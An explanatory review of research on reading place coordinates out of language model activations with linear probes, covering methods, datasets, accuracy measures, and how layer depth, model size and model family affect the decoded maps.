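# How layer, model size, place type and prompt affect the coordinates decoded from language models

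## How a place's coordinates are read out of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Although it isn't trained to draw maps, the numbers inside it as it processes the name of a town or a lake carry enough information for a simple regression to estimate where on Earth the place lies. In the best-known demonstration, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran nearly 40,000 place names through Meta's Llama-2 models and predicted latitude and longitude well enough to plot a recognisable map of the world.

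Before these models existed, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh (2012) predicted the positions of places in Middle-earth using only counts of which words occur together in the *Lord of the Rings* novels, a study cited in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024). In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested small language models on real cities and concluded that the models had learned only limited geography. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this result to the models' size. The largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 70 billion in the largest Llama-2 model.

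### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so a place name usually becomes several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that 97% of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names span more than one token, with a median of three, when split by the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models.

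Each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. The list has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. This starting point is layer 0. A stack of layers follows, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2, and each has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's list. A small feed-forward network then works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites what was there; each adds its output to a running total:

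activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. Everything a layer passes to later layers goes through this stream, so it is the natural place to look for information about a name.

Most studies read the activation at the last token of a place's name, because attention in models like Llama-2 lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The activation at "Los" is the same whether "Angeles" or "Alamos" comes next, and only the last token of the name has access to the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark also cite research on factual recall, which found that feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers write out facts about a subject mostly at the subject's final token. At layer 0, where attention has not yet acted, the activation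 is only the embedding of the name's last token and contains no information about the rest of the name.

The convention is not universal. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, averaged the activations of all the tokens in their prompt.

### Fitting the regression

The researcher first runs each place name through the language model, either alone or inside a short prompt (Godey and colleagues used "Where is X in the world?"), and saves the activation at the name's last token at every layer. For *n* places, this produces one table per layer, *A*, with *n* rows and as many columns as the residual stream has entries. A second table, *Y*, holds the true latitude and longitude of each place. The language model is not used after this step, and its weights never change.

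Next comes the random split. Four fifths of the places go into a training set and the remaining fifth into a test set; for the worldwide names that means about 31,700 and 7,900. On the training places, at one layer, the researcher fits a probe, a small model that turns activations into coordinates. The usual choice is ridge regression. It predicts *Y* as *AW*, where *W* contains one column of weights for latitude and one for longitude, and it picks the weights that minimise

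‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

which has the exact solution

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The first term of the minimised sum is the squared error in degrees. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty (λ = 0), this is ordinary least squares, which is risky with thousands of weights per coordinate. Many columns of *A* rise and fall together, and least squares can give them huge weights of opposite sign that cancel on the training names but produce wrong predictions for new ones. Ridge regression shrinks the weights by different amounts along independent directions of variation in *A*. Along a direction in which the activations have total squared spread *s*², the penalty multiplies the least-squares weight by *s*²/(*s*² + λ). Directions with a large spread therefore keep nearly all their weight, while those with a small spread,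 where noise is most likely to be mistaken for signal, lose most of it. As λ grows, every prediction approaches a single constant, which is the average position of the training places if the probe includes an intercept, as Barenholtz's does.

Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predict the coordinates of each training place from a fit to all the others, and they keep the value with the smallest error. They then measure the probe's accuracy on the test places, which played no part in choosing λ, and publish it as the score for that layer. They repeat the fit at the next layer, and accuracy typically climbs through the first half of the model.

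Researchers use a simple linear probe because a more flexible one might learn the geography from the training answers, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. As a check, Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the ridge regression with a neural network of 256 hidden units. For places worldwide, R², the share of variance explained, rose only slightly, from 0.881 to 0.897 for the smallest Llama-2 and from 0.911 to 0.926 for the largest. For places in New York City, it fell. Chen and colleagues did find a consistent benefit from nonlinear probes, and a larger one in GPT-Neo, a model of 1.3 billion parameters, so the case for linear probes is weaker in small models. Researchers still probe models layer by layer. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with recent models that they had trained to describe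 locations in Los Angeles and London.

With a random split, if a village in Bavaria is in the test set, dozens of other Bavarian places are probably in the training set. The score therefore measures accuracy on new names from familiar regions. Predicting coordinates in a country or continent that was left out of the training set entirely is much harder.

### The three sets of places

Gurnee and Tegmark released three sets of place names, called World, USA and New York City. Godey and colleagues reused World, as did Barenholtz, while Chen and colleagues took their cities from a separate database.

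The World dataset has 39,585 place names: towns and other populated places, natural features such as the Caspian Sea, and structures such as St. Peter's Basilica. Gurnee and Tegmark drew them from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and dropped every place whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, or roughly five a day. Page views are a proxy for fame, and a model can hardly have learned the position of a place that its training text barely mentions.

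About a quarter of the World names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Reading such a name at its last token would give the probe the word "Iowa" directly. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County", which keeps them unambiguous and moves the state away from the last token. Attention can still carry information about the state forward to that token.

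The USA dataset has 29,997 names in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. It includes the American structures and natural features from World, which were filtered by page views, and adds colleges, counties, cities and postal codes. These additions are filtered mostly by population, which excludes cities with fewer than 500 people, for example. When places share a name, as 31 Washington Counties do, the dataset keeps one only if it has at least twice the population of its nearest namesake.

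The New York City dataset has 19,838 names from the city government's list of points of interest, including schools, churches, bridges, transport facilities and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the lowest accuracy on this dataset because most of the names are obscure. Many entries are buildings within a single complex, such as LaGuardia Airport. They split the data randomly, except that they kept all the buildings in a complex together in either the training set or the test set, so that the position of a test building could not be inferred from others in its complex.

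World relies on English Wikipedia, so it over-represents English-speaking countries. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this and also note that the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country. Among names that contain at least one word from a large English vocabulary, Barenholtz counts 9,953 in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. Oceania has about 50% more of these names than Africa, with a few per cent of its population. An average score over World therefore mostly reflects places that English speakers read about.

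### Measures of accuracy

The usual headline number is R². For one coordinate,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that predicts the mean position for every place, and negative for one that does worse. Because R² uses squared errors, it is very sensitive to large misses.

Spearman correlation compares the predicted and true rankings of the places, regardless of the size of the errors. If the probe puts the places in the right order from south to north, it scores 1 for latitude even when every latitude is wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark average the correlations for latitude and longitude.

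They also devised the proximity error. For each place, this is the fraction of all the places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. They then average these fractions. A perfect score is 0, and chance gives 0.5. They devised this measure because how serious an error of a given distance is depends on the region. For example, a 500 km error is serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States but minor in Siberia.

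Median error in kilometres is the easiest measure to picture, since half the predictions fall within it. The distance runs along the Earth's surface, and the haversine formula that Chen and colleagues give will compute it. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, a longitude difference Δλ and a latitude difference Δφ, on a sphere of radius *r*,

distance = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) )

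Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard reported the mean distance instead, which a few wild misses can inflate.

These measures can disagree sharply. For example, suppose two invented probes decode the positions of five cities, rounded to whole degrees. Probe A moves every city halfway towards the average position of the five, much as an overly strong ridge penalty would. Probe B places four cities exactly right but puts São Paulo in Lisbon, as if the Portuguese name had outweighed all other information about the city.

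| City | True latitude, longitude | Probe A | Miss (km) | Probe B | Miss (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 36, 140 | 31.6, 84 | 5,100 | 36, 140 | 0 |
| New York | 41, −74 | 34.1, −23 | 4,500 | 41, −74 | 0 |
| Shanghai | 31, 121 | 29.1, 74.5 | 4,400 | 31, 121 | 0 |
| São Paulo | −24, −47 | 1.6, −9.5 | 4,900 | 39, −9 | 8,000 |
| London | 52, 0 | 39.6, 14 | 1,700 | 52, 0 | 0 |

Probe A puts New York in the middle of the Atlantic and has a median error of 4,500 km. Its R² is still 0.75 on both coordinates, because it halves each city's deviation from the mean, which leaves a quarter of the squared error. Its Spearman correlation is 1. Probe B has a median error of zero. Its R² is 0.96 for longitude but −0.13 for latitude, because the squared error from its single 63-degree miss exceeds the sum of the five true latitudes' squared deviations from their mean. Averaged over the two coordinates,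 its R² is 0.42 and its Spearman correlation is 0.85. The proximity error is 0.04 for both probes, so it does not distinguish them. Under A, Tokyo's prediction lies closer to Shanghai than Shanghai's own prediction does, and under B, New York lies closer to São Paulo than Lisbon does.

In real data, too, nearly equal R² values can come with different median errors. Barenholtz compared activations from Pythia-2.8B with static vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per Wikipedia article, learned from the words and links around it. On the same 5,984 test places, R² was 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude with Pythia, and 0.79 for both with the static vectors. The median error was 1,192 km with Pythia, about half the 2,448 km with the static vectors.

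Barenholtz also uses within-country correlation to isolate detail inside countries. This measure subtracts each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlates what remains. A predictor based only on each place's country scores zero.

R² should be compared with a higher baseline than 0. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name and no language model. This gave an R² of 0.61 on World, 0.46 on USA and 0.33 on New York City, presumably with help from state names, borough names and street numbers. The published scores for the largest Llama-2 are 0.91, 0.86 and 0.36. Its activations therefore close 77% of the gap between the spelling score and 1 on World and 75% on USA, but only 4% on New York City, where the smallest Llama-2 (0.22) does worse than spelling. A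 better spelling-based method would raise the baseline further. The World and USA scores are still well above the spelling baseline, but the New York City scores are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

### Flat coordinates and the globe

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a regression. Two points on the equator at 179° east and 179° west are 222 km apart, but the regression treats them as 358 degrees apart and heavily penalises a prediction that falls just across the 180° meridian. Degrees of longitude also shrink towards the poles, so the same squared error represents different distances at different latitudes. Chen and colleagues raised both objections and trained some of their probes to minimise surface distance instead. In their plots for GPT-Neo, the probe trained on squared error in degrees produced shapeless clusters with China and Japan intermingled,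 while the probe trained on surface distance separated the countries.

Another remedy is to change the target. A point with latitude φ and longitude λ has a position on a globe of radius 1 given by

(x, y, z) = (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

Software that turns coordinates into inputs for neural networks often uses this formula. *CartoVec* (2026), a method for describing locations from map data, uses it because it removes both the jump at the 180° meridian and the problem at the poles, where longitude is undefined. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) lists it alongside an alternative that keeps the sine and cosine of each angle. The formula converts the two equatorial points to (−0.9998, 0.0175, 0) and (−0.9998, −0.0175, 0), which are close together, as the points are on the globe.

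A linear probe can predict these three numbers as easily as two. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, did so with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using activations from 70% of the way through the model. On a held-out fifth of the World names, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between true and predicted points was 535 miles, or about 860 km. This somewhat understates the method's error, because the author had first removed some 7,000 places whose country the model could not name. Latitude and longitude remain the standard target, mainly so that results can be compared with those of Gurnee and Tegmark. This choice does little harm over most of the map and mainly affects places near the 180° meridian, such as Fiji and the far east of Russia.

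Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, do without a fitted probe. They take a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtract the vectors at one end from those at the other to get a direction, and rank everything else along it. This works on commercial models that return only a final vector for each text, but it gives an ordering rather than coordinates.

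### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that a regression trained on known coordinates can recover a place's position from the activations, but it does not show that the language model uses that information. The regression can use any weighted combination of thousands of numbers, including one that no later layer responds to. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this limit in their own result, and add that the probe might be assembling coordinates from simpler features, which would be the ones the model actually uses.

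To show that a model uses the coordinates a probe decodes, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, then set one such neuron in the smallest Llama-2 to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. Several of the ten predictions that worsened most were of the word "Europe", for example at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there. For another neuron, the worst-affected predictions were mainly climate classifications. Because these lists include only the worst cases, they show that the neurons matter in some contexts but not how much they matter in general.

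Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In GPT-Neo and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa-v2, they changed the activations for a city so that the decoded coordinates moved closer to its true location. The model's later activations and next-word predictions then identified the city's country more accurately. Moving the coordinates away from the true location reduced that accuracy. So at least part of what a probe reads affects what the model produces. It is harder to say whether that part is a position, since a change that moves the coordinates towards Tokyo may equally move the activations towards "Japan".

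## Accuracy by layer

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe at each layer of three sizes of Llama-2 and six of Pythia, ranging from 160 million to 70 billion parameters. They used their three sets of places and three sets of dated items, such as historical figures and news headlines. R² follows a similar curve throughout, rising smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelling off. Larger models level off at a higher R², but at roughly the same relative depth.

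The plateau fits the way the residual stream works. Layers only add to the stream, so the information that early and middle layers write about a place's position tends to stay there for a probe to read. Later layers may be doing something else and leaving that information intact, so a flat curve after the halfway point is not evidence that they are still working on geography. The curves also show only R², which depends mostly on large errors, so they would hardly change if later layers corrected many positions by a hundred kilometres or so.

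Gurnee and Tegmark used the layer at about 60% of each model's depth when they needed a single layer. This was layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and their maps from Llama-2-70B use layer 50 of 80. The two "space neurons" they switched off in Llama-2-7B are at a similar depth, in layer 20. Since 60% is past the point where the curves flatten, a somewhat different choice should give nearly the same score. Barenholtz's results are consistent with this. With Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.89 for both latitude and longitude at layer 19 and 0.88 for both at layer 24, on slightly different splits of the places. With Pythia-2.8B, R² was 0.75 for latitude and 0.79 for longitude at layer 19, and 0.76 and 0.79 at layer 24.

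### The starting point

Gurnee and Tegmark's curves begin at layer 1, so they don't show how accurately a probe can decode coordinates before the model does any processing. Barenholtz measured this on 6,690 test places from the World dataset. The table gives R² for latitude and longitude.

| Activation | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, last token of the name | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
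| Layer 0, average over all tokens of the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| Layer 24 of 32, last token of the name | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

A probe explains about half the variance from the embedding of the last token alone, which is often only a fragment of a word. The last token can still indicate where a place is. For example, "County" suggests an English-speaking country, and endings such as "-stan" or "-ville" are also regional. Garg's spelling baseline for World is higher, at 0.61.

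The layers therefore contribute only the rise above about 0.5. Averaged over the two coordinates, Llama-2-7B's layers explain about three quarters of the variance that the last token's embedding leaves unexplained, and Pythia-2.8B's explain about half. Most of this improvement comes from placing names in the right country. The two models start almost level, so Llama-2-7B's advantage must come from its layers.

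The probe's size does not explain the rise either. Activations have the same length at every layer of a model, so the probe has as many weights at layer 0 as at layer 24. When Barenholtz compressed the Llama-2-7B activations at layer 24 to 300 numbers per place, R² fell only to 0.86 and 0.87.

### Joining the pieces of a name

Accuracy rises in the early layers partly because the model has to combine the parts of a place's name before it can recall facts about the place. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, whose first word could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

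Detokenization is the joining of tokens into words and names. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes it as the first of four stages in a model's processing. As evidence, it reports that early layers direct more of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers do, as expected if early layers join neighbouring fragments. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds signs of the process in a model's weights, without running any text through the model.

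In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama-2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and fed them to the model in two pieces, using the intact word's activation as the correct answer. Near the end of the model, they measured the cosine similarity between the two activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The results varied widely between splits, with a similarity of 0.91 to "poor" for "po" + "or" but 0.48 to "error" for "err" + "or".

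They then paired a successful split with a failed one and copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run. If this moved the failed run towards the successful word, that component carried information needed to build the word. In pairs with the same last piece, such as "poor" and "error", copying the attention output in the second of the model's 32 layers closed 53% of the gap between the two runs on average, the largest effect of any single component. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying that attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

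Models need more layers to join the pieces of longer words. A third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, most of the joining took place within the first 6–30% of layers. The number of layers depended on how a model encodes token order. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama-2 and Pythia, took one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten.

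These experiments used only words common enough to have their own token, which many place names don't. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers some evidence on real names by matching places to individual neurons. For the 38 places it lists alphabetically from Afghanistan to Kuala Lumpur, every neuron is in layers 0 to 4. Cape Town and Kuala Lumpur both have neurons in layer 3, and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share one in layer 1. These layers agree with Busigin and Pinter's results, but the paper marks only about two thirds of the 38 matches as trustworthy, and a neuron that responds to a place's name doesn't necessarily encode its position.

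### Why joining is not enough

In Gurnee and Tegmark's curves, accuracy keeps rising until about 50% relative depth. Joining the tokens of a place's name should improve accuracy only until about 30%, so it doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. The later gain most likely comes from factual recall, since the model can add what it has learned about the place once the name is complete.

Barenholtz tested the role of joining more directly by averaging a name's input embeddings over all its tokens, which gives the probe every piece of the name without any processing. If the last token did worse only because it lacks the rest of the name, the average should score close to layer 24. It reaches only 0.53 and 0.60 in Llama-2-7B, which is about a tenth of the total gain, and the proportion is similar in Pythia-2.8B.

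Averaging is a crude way to combine tokens, though. It discards their order, and averaging "New" and "York" is not the same as recognising "New York" as a place. The test shows that access to the other tokens explains little of the gain by itself, but it can't separate recognising a place from recalling its location. The two may overlap. Godey and colleagues mention Fully, a Swiss town whose name is also an ordinary English word. A model that has recognised "Fully" as the Swiss town already has most of the information needed to locate it.

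Chen and colleagues provide a second check, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. They averaged activations over a whole prompt that named both the city and its administrative district ("London, Ontario"), so their probe had access to the full name at every layer. The probe's error still fell until about layer 12, which means the model's processing added something the tokens alone did not supply.

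### Disagreement over the best layer

Several studies report their best results at or near the last layer, which seems to conflict with a plateau that starts halfway through the layers. Their methods differ in several ways.

| Study | Models | Activation read | Probe | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2, Pythia | Last token of the name | Ridge regression | Level from about halfway |
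| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B, Pythia-2.8B | Last token of the name | Ridge regression | Layer 24 of 32 in both |
| Godey and colleagues | Many families, mostly small models | Last token of the name | Ridge regression | Generally the last |
| Chen and colleagues | DeBERTa-v2, GPT-Neo | Average over the whole prompt | Linear and nonlinear | Later layers, but level from about layer 12 in DeBERTa-v2 |
| Chu and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS | A position in the answer | Small neural network | Near the last |

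Chen and colleagues report results broadly consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's. They found lower errors in later layers than in earlier ones, but in DeBERTa-v2 the linear probe improved little after about layer 12 of the 24 plotted. Their maps from GPT-Neo also look similar at layer 12 and at the last layer.

Chu and colleagues used descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, on which they had also fine-tuned (further trained) their models. They asked for the coordinates of a description such as "five-minute walk from the beach", began the model's reply with the description followed by "is at", and read the activation at the point where the coordinates would follow. They trained a small neural network on the activations from each of five layers. In most settings the error fell substantially towards the later layers and was lowest near the last.

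Model size doesn't explain the split. Godey and colleagues' result would make sense if small models needed all their layers to do what larger ones finish halfway. But Gurnee and Tegmark found that accuracy levels off about halfway through even in Pythia models as small as 160 million parameters, and it levels off in DeBERTa-v2 too. Chu and colleagues found the lowest error in the late layers of models with 9 to 20 billion parameters.

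Fine-tuning and the type of probe can't be the general explanation either, because Godey and colleagues used models without fine-tuning and the same ridge regression as Gurnee and Tegmark. One or both could still have contributed to Chu and colleagues' result.

Reading position is a more likely explanation in their case. The model processes the description first, and attention must then carry the relevant information to where the answer begins. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the next token that each intermediate layer would predict at that point when a model was recalling a fact. One-token answers first ranked highly at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. When the answer had several tokens, as coordinates do, its first token did not appear until layer 25 in either model. A probe at an answer position should therefore do best in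 late layers, even if the place's coordinates could be decoded at its name in much earlier ones. Probing the same fine-tuned models at both positions would test this.

Godey and colleagues also read the activation at the last token of the name, and their models included Llama-2 and Pythia, so token position does not explain their result. Their prompt adds little difference, because in those two model families only its words "Where is", which come before the name, can affect that activation.

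The most plausible explanation is a near-tie between layers. Godey and colleagues name the best layer but give no scores for the others. If accuracy rises slightly along the plateau, the last layer will usually score best, while a layer halfway through the model scores almost as well. The best layer can also change with the task. In Pythia-2.8B, Barenholtz's selection procedure chose layer 24 for places but layer 28 for the death years of historical figures.

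Some of the small models may also have a real late peak. The smallest GPT-2 has only 12 layers and learns a vector for each position. If it needs at least five layers to combine the tokens of a name, as Busigin and Pinter's results for such models suggest, it has few left in which to recall facts and reach a plateau. Scores at every layer of these models would show whether the peak is real. Busigin and Pinter avoided the last layer of their models because it reshapes the activation to predict the next token. If that reshaping removed much geographic information, accuracy should fall at the last layer, but Godey and colleagues' result suggests that it removes little in most of their models.

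### How choosing a layer can inflate a score

When layers are nearly tied, it is also risky to pick the best one by its score on the test places. Each layer's test score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which places are in the test set. The layer with the highest score probably had an error in its favour, so on average its score overstates its accuracy.

Suppose that *k* layers on the plateau are equally accurate. Suppose also that their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two layers' errors is ρ. The highest score then exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

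c · σ · √(1 − ρ)

where *c* is the average value of the largest of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For the 16 layers in the second half of Llama-2-7B, *c* is about 1.77. The correlation ρ should be high, because all the layers use the same test places and neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. With illustrative values of σ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, the inflation is about 0.006. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.018.

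An inflation of 0.006 is small compared with an R² of 0.88, but it is enough to change which layer comes first. It also raises the scores of deep models slightly more, because they have more layers to choose from. *c* is about 1.27 for the 6 layers in the second half of Pythia-160M and 2.16 for the 40 in the second half of Llama-2-70B. The inflation is greater when the test set is small, as it is for a single country or city borough, because σ is larger.

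To avoid this bias, Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training places as a validation set and chose layer 24, which scored best on it out of the ten layers he had saved. He then refitted the probe at that layer on all the training places and scored it once on the test set. For tests on unseen continents, he fixed the layer at 19 in advance, because the training set contains places from every continent and using it to choose a layer would let places from the continent being tested influence the choice.

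Gurnee and Tegmark also had little room to choose layers by test score, because they used one relative depth for all models and datasets. Barenholtz's probe on Llama-2-7B, at a layer chosen without the test data, had an average R² of 0.87 on the World test places, compared with the 0.88 that Gurnee and Tegmark published. Godey and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they probably chose their best layers by test score. This probably inflated their R² values only slightly, because the test set has almost 8,000 places. It gives more reason to doubt their ranking of the layers than the R² values themselves.

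### Comparing layers without a probe

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, compared layers without fitting a regression to coordinates. They looked for spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. House prices usually show it, since expensive houses tend to stand near other expensive houses. The standard measure is Moran's I. If a neuron has the value *x*ᵢ at place *i*, then

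I = (n / W) · [Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)] / [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²]

*n* is the number of places, *x̄* is the neuron's average value, *wᵢⱼ* is a weight that is positive when places *i* and *j* are neighbours and zero otherwise, and *W* is the sum of these weights. A result well above 0 means that neighbours tend to have similar values, a result near 0 means no spatial pattern, and a negative result means that neighbours tend to have different values.

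Researchers ran 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states through Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They recorded 4,096 values at each of layers 7, 15 and 31, counting from 0, to represent early, middle and late processing. The values came from between the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer and were averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. Of the 12,288 values across the three layers, which the researchers call neurons, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3.

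This total combines the three layers, and De Sabbata and colleagues give no separate counts, so it can't show where geographic information is strongest. They compare the layers using only a few example neurons. One at layer 7 has high values in New York State and Northern Ireland, and its values in Italy increase from north to south. One at layer 15 has almost the same pattern. Another at layer 15 has high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands and low values in large cities such as London and New York. At layer 31, the neuron with the strongest autocorrelation separates New York State from Pennsylvania but forms a patchwork across Italy. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the last layer returns to local or very broad patterns, but these are too few neurons to establish a trend.

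The prompts also make autocorrelation easier to find. Each name came with its region, as in "[place], Northern Ireland", and the averaging included the region's tokens. A neuron that responded only to the words "Northern Ireland" would have similar values at all the places there, even if the model had no information about the individual towns. The gradient across Italy is more informative, because the prompts included the names of provinces but not the words "north" or "south". It suggests that the model already has some information about position a quarter of the way through its layers, where Gurnee and Tegmark's curves are still rising. But the neuron may be responding to the province names rather than the town names.

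At layer 15 they also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only some of which are active for any one input. Only about 150 of its 32,768 features were active for any of the places, and 67 passed the same test for autocorrelation. One is active for places across southern Italy, a region that no prompt named. Another is active for large cities, including New York, London and Milan, so the middle layer encodes some information about a place's type as well as its position.

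## Accuracy by model size and model family

In every model Gurnee and Tegmark tested, accuracy levels off at about the same relative depth, but at a higher R² in larger models. How much size helps depends on the set of places and on how one measures the gain. Model family can matter just as much, since coordinates decoded from Llama-2 are much more accurate than those from Pythia models of almost the same size.

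### From 7 to 70 billion parameters

Meta trained all three sizes of Llama-2 on the same amount of text, so the differences between their scores come from size. The first three rows below are Gurnee and Tegmark's R² values for linear probes at 60% relative depth. The other rows are calculated from these values.

| | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
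| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Rise in R², 7B to 70B | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.140 |
| Rise as a share of the 7B score | 3% | 8% | 64% |
| Fall in unexplained variance | 25% | 32% | 18% |

New York City has the largest absolute gain in R², and World has the smallest. But World had little room to improve, because a perfect probe would add only 0.119 to the 7B score. The proportional drop in unexplained variance (1 − R²) takes this into account. On World, unexplained variance falls by a quarter, from 0.119 to 0.089. By this measure, the USA map gains most and the New York City map gains least.

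New York City again improves the most when scores are compared with Garg's spelling baseline. The share of the gap between the baseline's score and 1 that the activations close rises from 70% to 77% on World, from 63% to 75% on USA, and from −17% to 4% on New York City. Most of the New York City gain only brings the model up to the level of the baseline, which uses only letters.

The gains in the table are smaller when measured as distance, because the root-mean-square error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. A tenfold increase in parameters reduces this error by about 14% on World, 18% on USA and 9% on New York City.

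The three sizes are also unevenly spaced, since the 13B model is nearly twice the size of the 7B model and the 70B model is more than five times the size of the 13B. On World, the unexplained variance falls by about 14% per doubling of parameters from 7B to 13B, and by 6% per doubling from 13B to 70B. The figures are 14% and 10% on USA, and 3% and 7% on New York City. Three points are too few to fit a curve, and the New York City score rises by only 0.018 from 7B to 13B. When Garg resampled the New York City test places, the 95% interval for the spelling score ran from 0.29 to 0.37. Two models tested on the same places differ less by chance than that interval implies, but a rise of 0.018 could still be noise. The rise of 0.122 from 13B to 70B is much less likely to be noise.

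Gurnee and Tegmark average the proximity error over countries, states or boroughs, which keeps a country with thousands of places from dominating the result.

| Proximity error, random split | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.331 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 | 0.144 | 0.319 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.262 |

On World, the largest model does no better than the smallest, and it does hardly any better on countries missing from the probe's training data. One possible reason is that the gain in R² comes from countries with many places, which count for little in an average over countries. Another is that the larger model makes fewer very large errors. A prediction on the wrong side of an ocean adds a huge squared error, but its proximity error cannot exceed 1. Scores for each country at each size would show which explanation is right.

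Gurnee and Tegmark saw the New York City result as a hint that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg suggests that larger models may instead make better use of clues in the names, such as borough names and numbers. The 70B score of 0.36 lies inside the interval for the spelling score, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would give the probe both the activations and the letter counts, and measure how much the activations improve on the letter counts alone at each model size. If that improvement grew with size, better use of spelling would not be enough to explain the rise in score.

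### Llama-2 and Pythia

R² also rises with size across the six Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This comparison isolates the effect of size particularly well, because the developers trained every model on the same text in the same order. The Pythia models score far below Llama-2, however. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on more text, 2 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Because of Pythia's lower scores, they left it out of the rest of their paper, so their results on prompts, types of place and held-out regions apply only to Llama-2.

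At layer 24, Barenholtz decoded coordinates more accurately from Llama-2-7B than from Pythia-2.8B, with an average R² of 0.88 against 0.78. On the places he matched to Wikipedia articles, the median error was 758 km for Llama and 1,192 km for Pythia. The two models differ in size as well as family, so these results give only a rough idea of the gap between families.

Size probably accounts for only a small part of this. Across the Llama-2 range, each doubling of parameters removes about 8% of the unexplained variance on World, and between the two smallest models the rate is 14% per doubling. At similar rates, growing Pythia from 2.8 to 7 billion parameters would remove 11–18%. The actual difference is 47%. Small models may improve faster than this, but Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison at nearly equal sizes also shows a clear gap.

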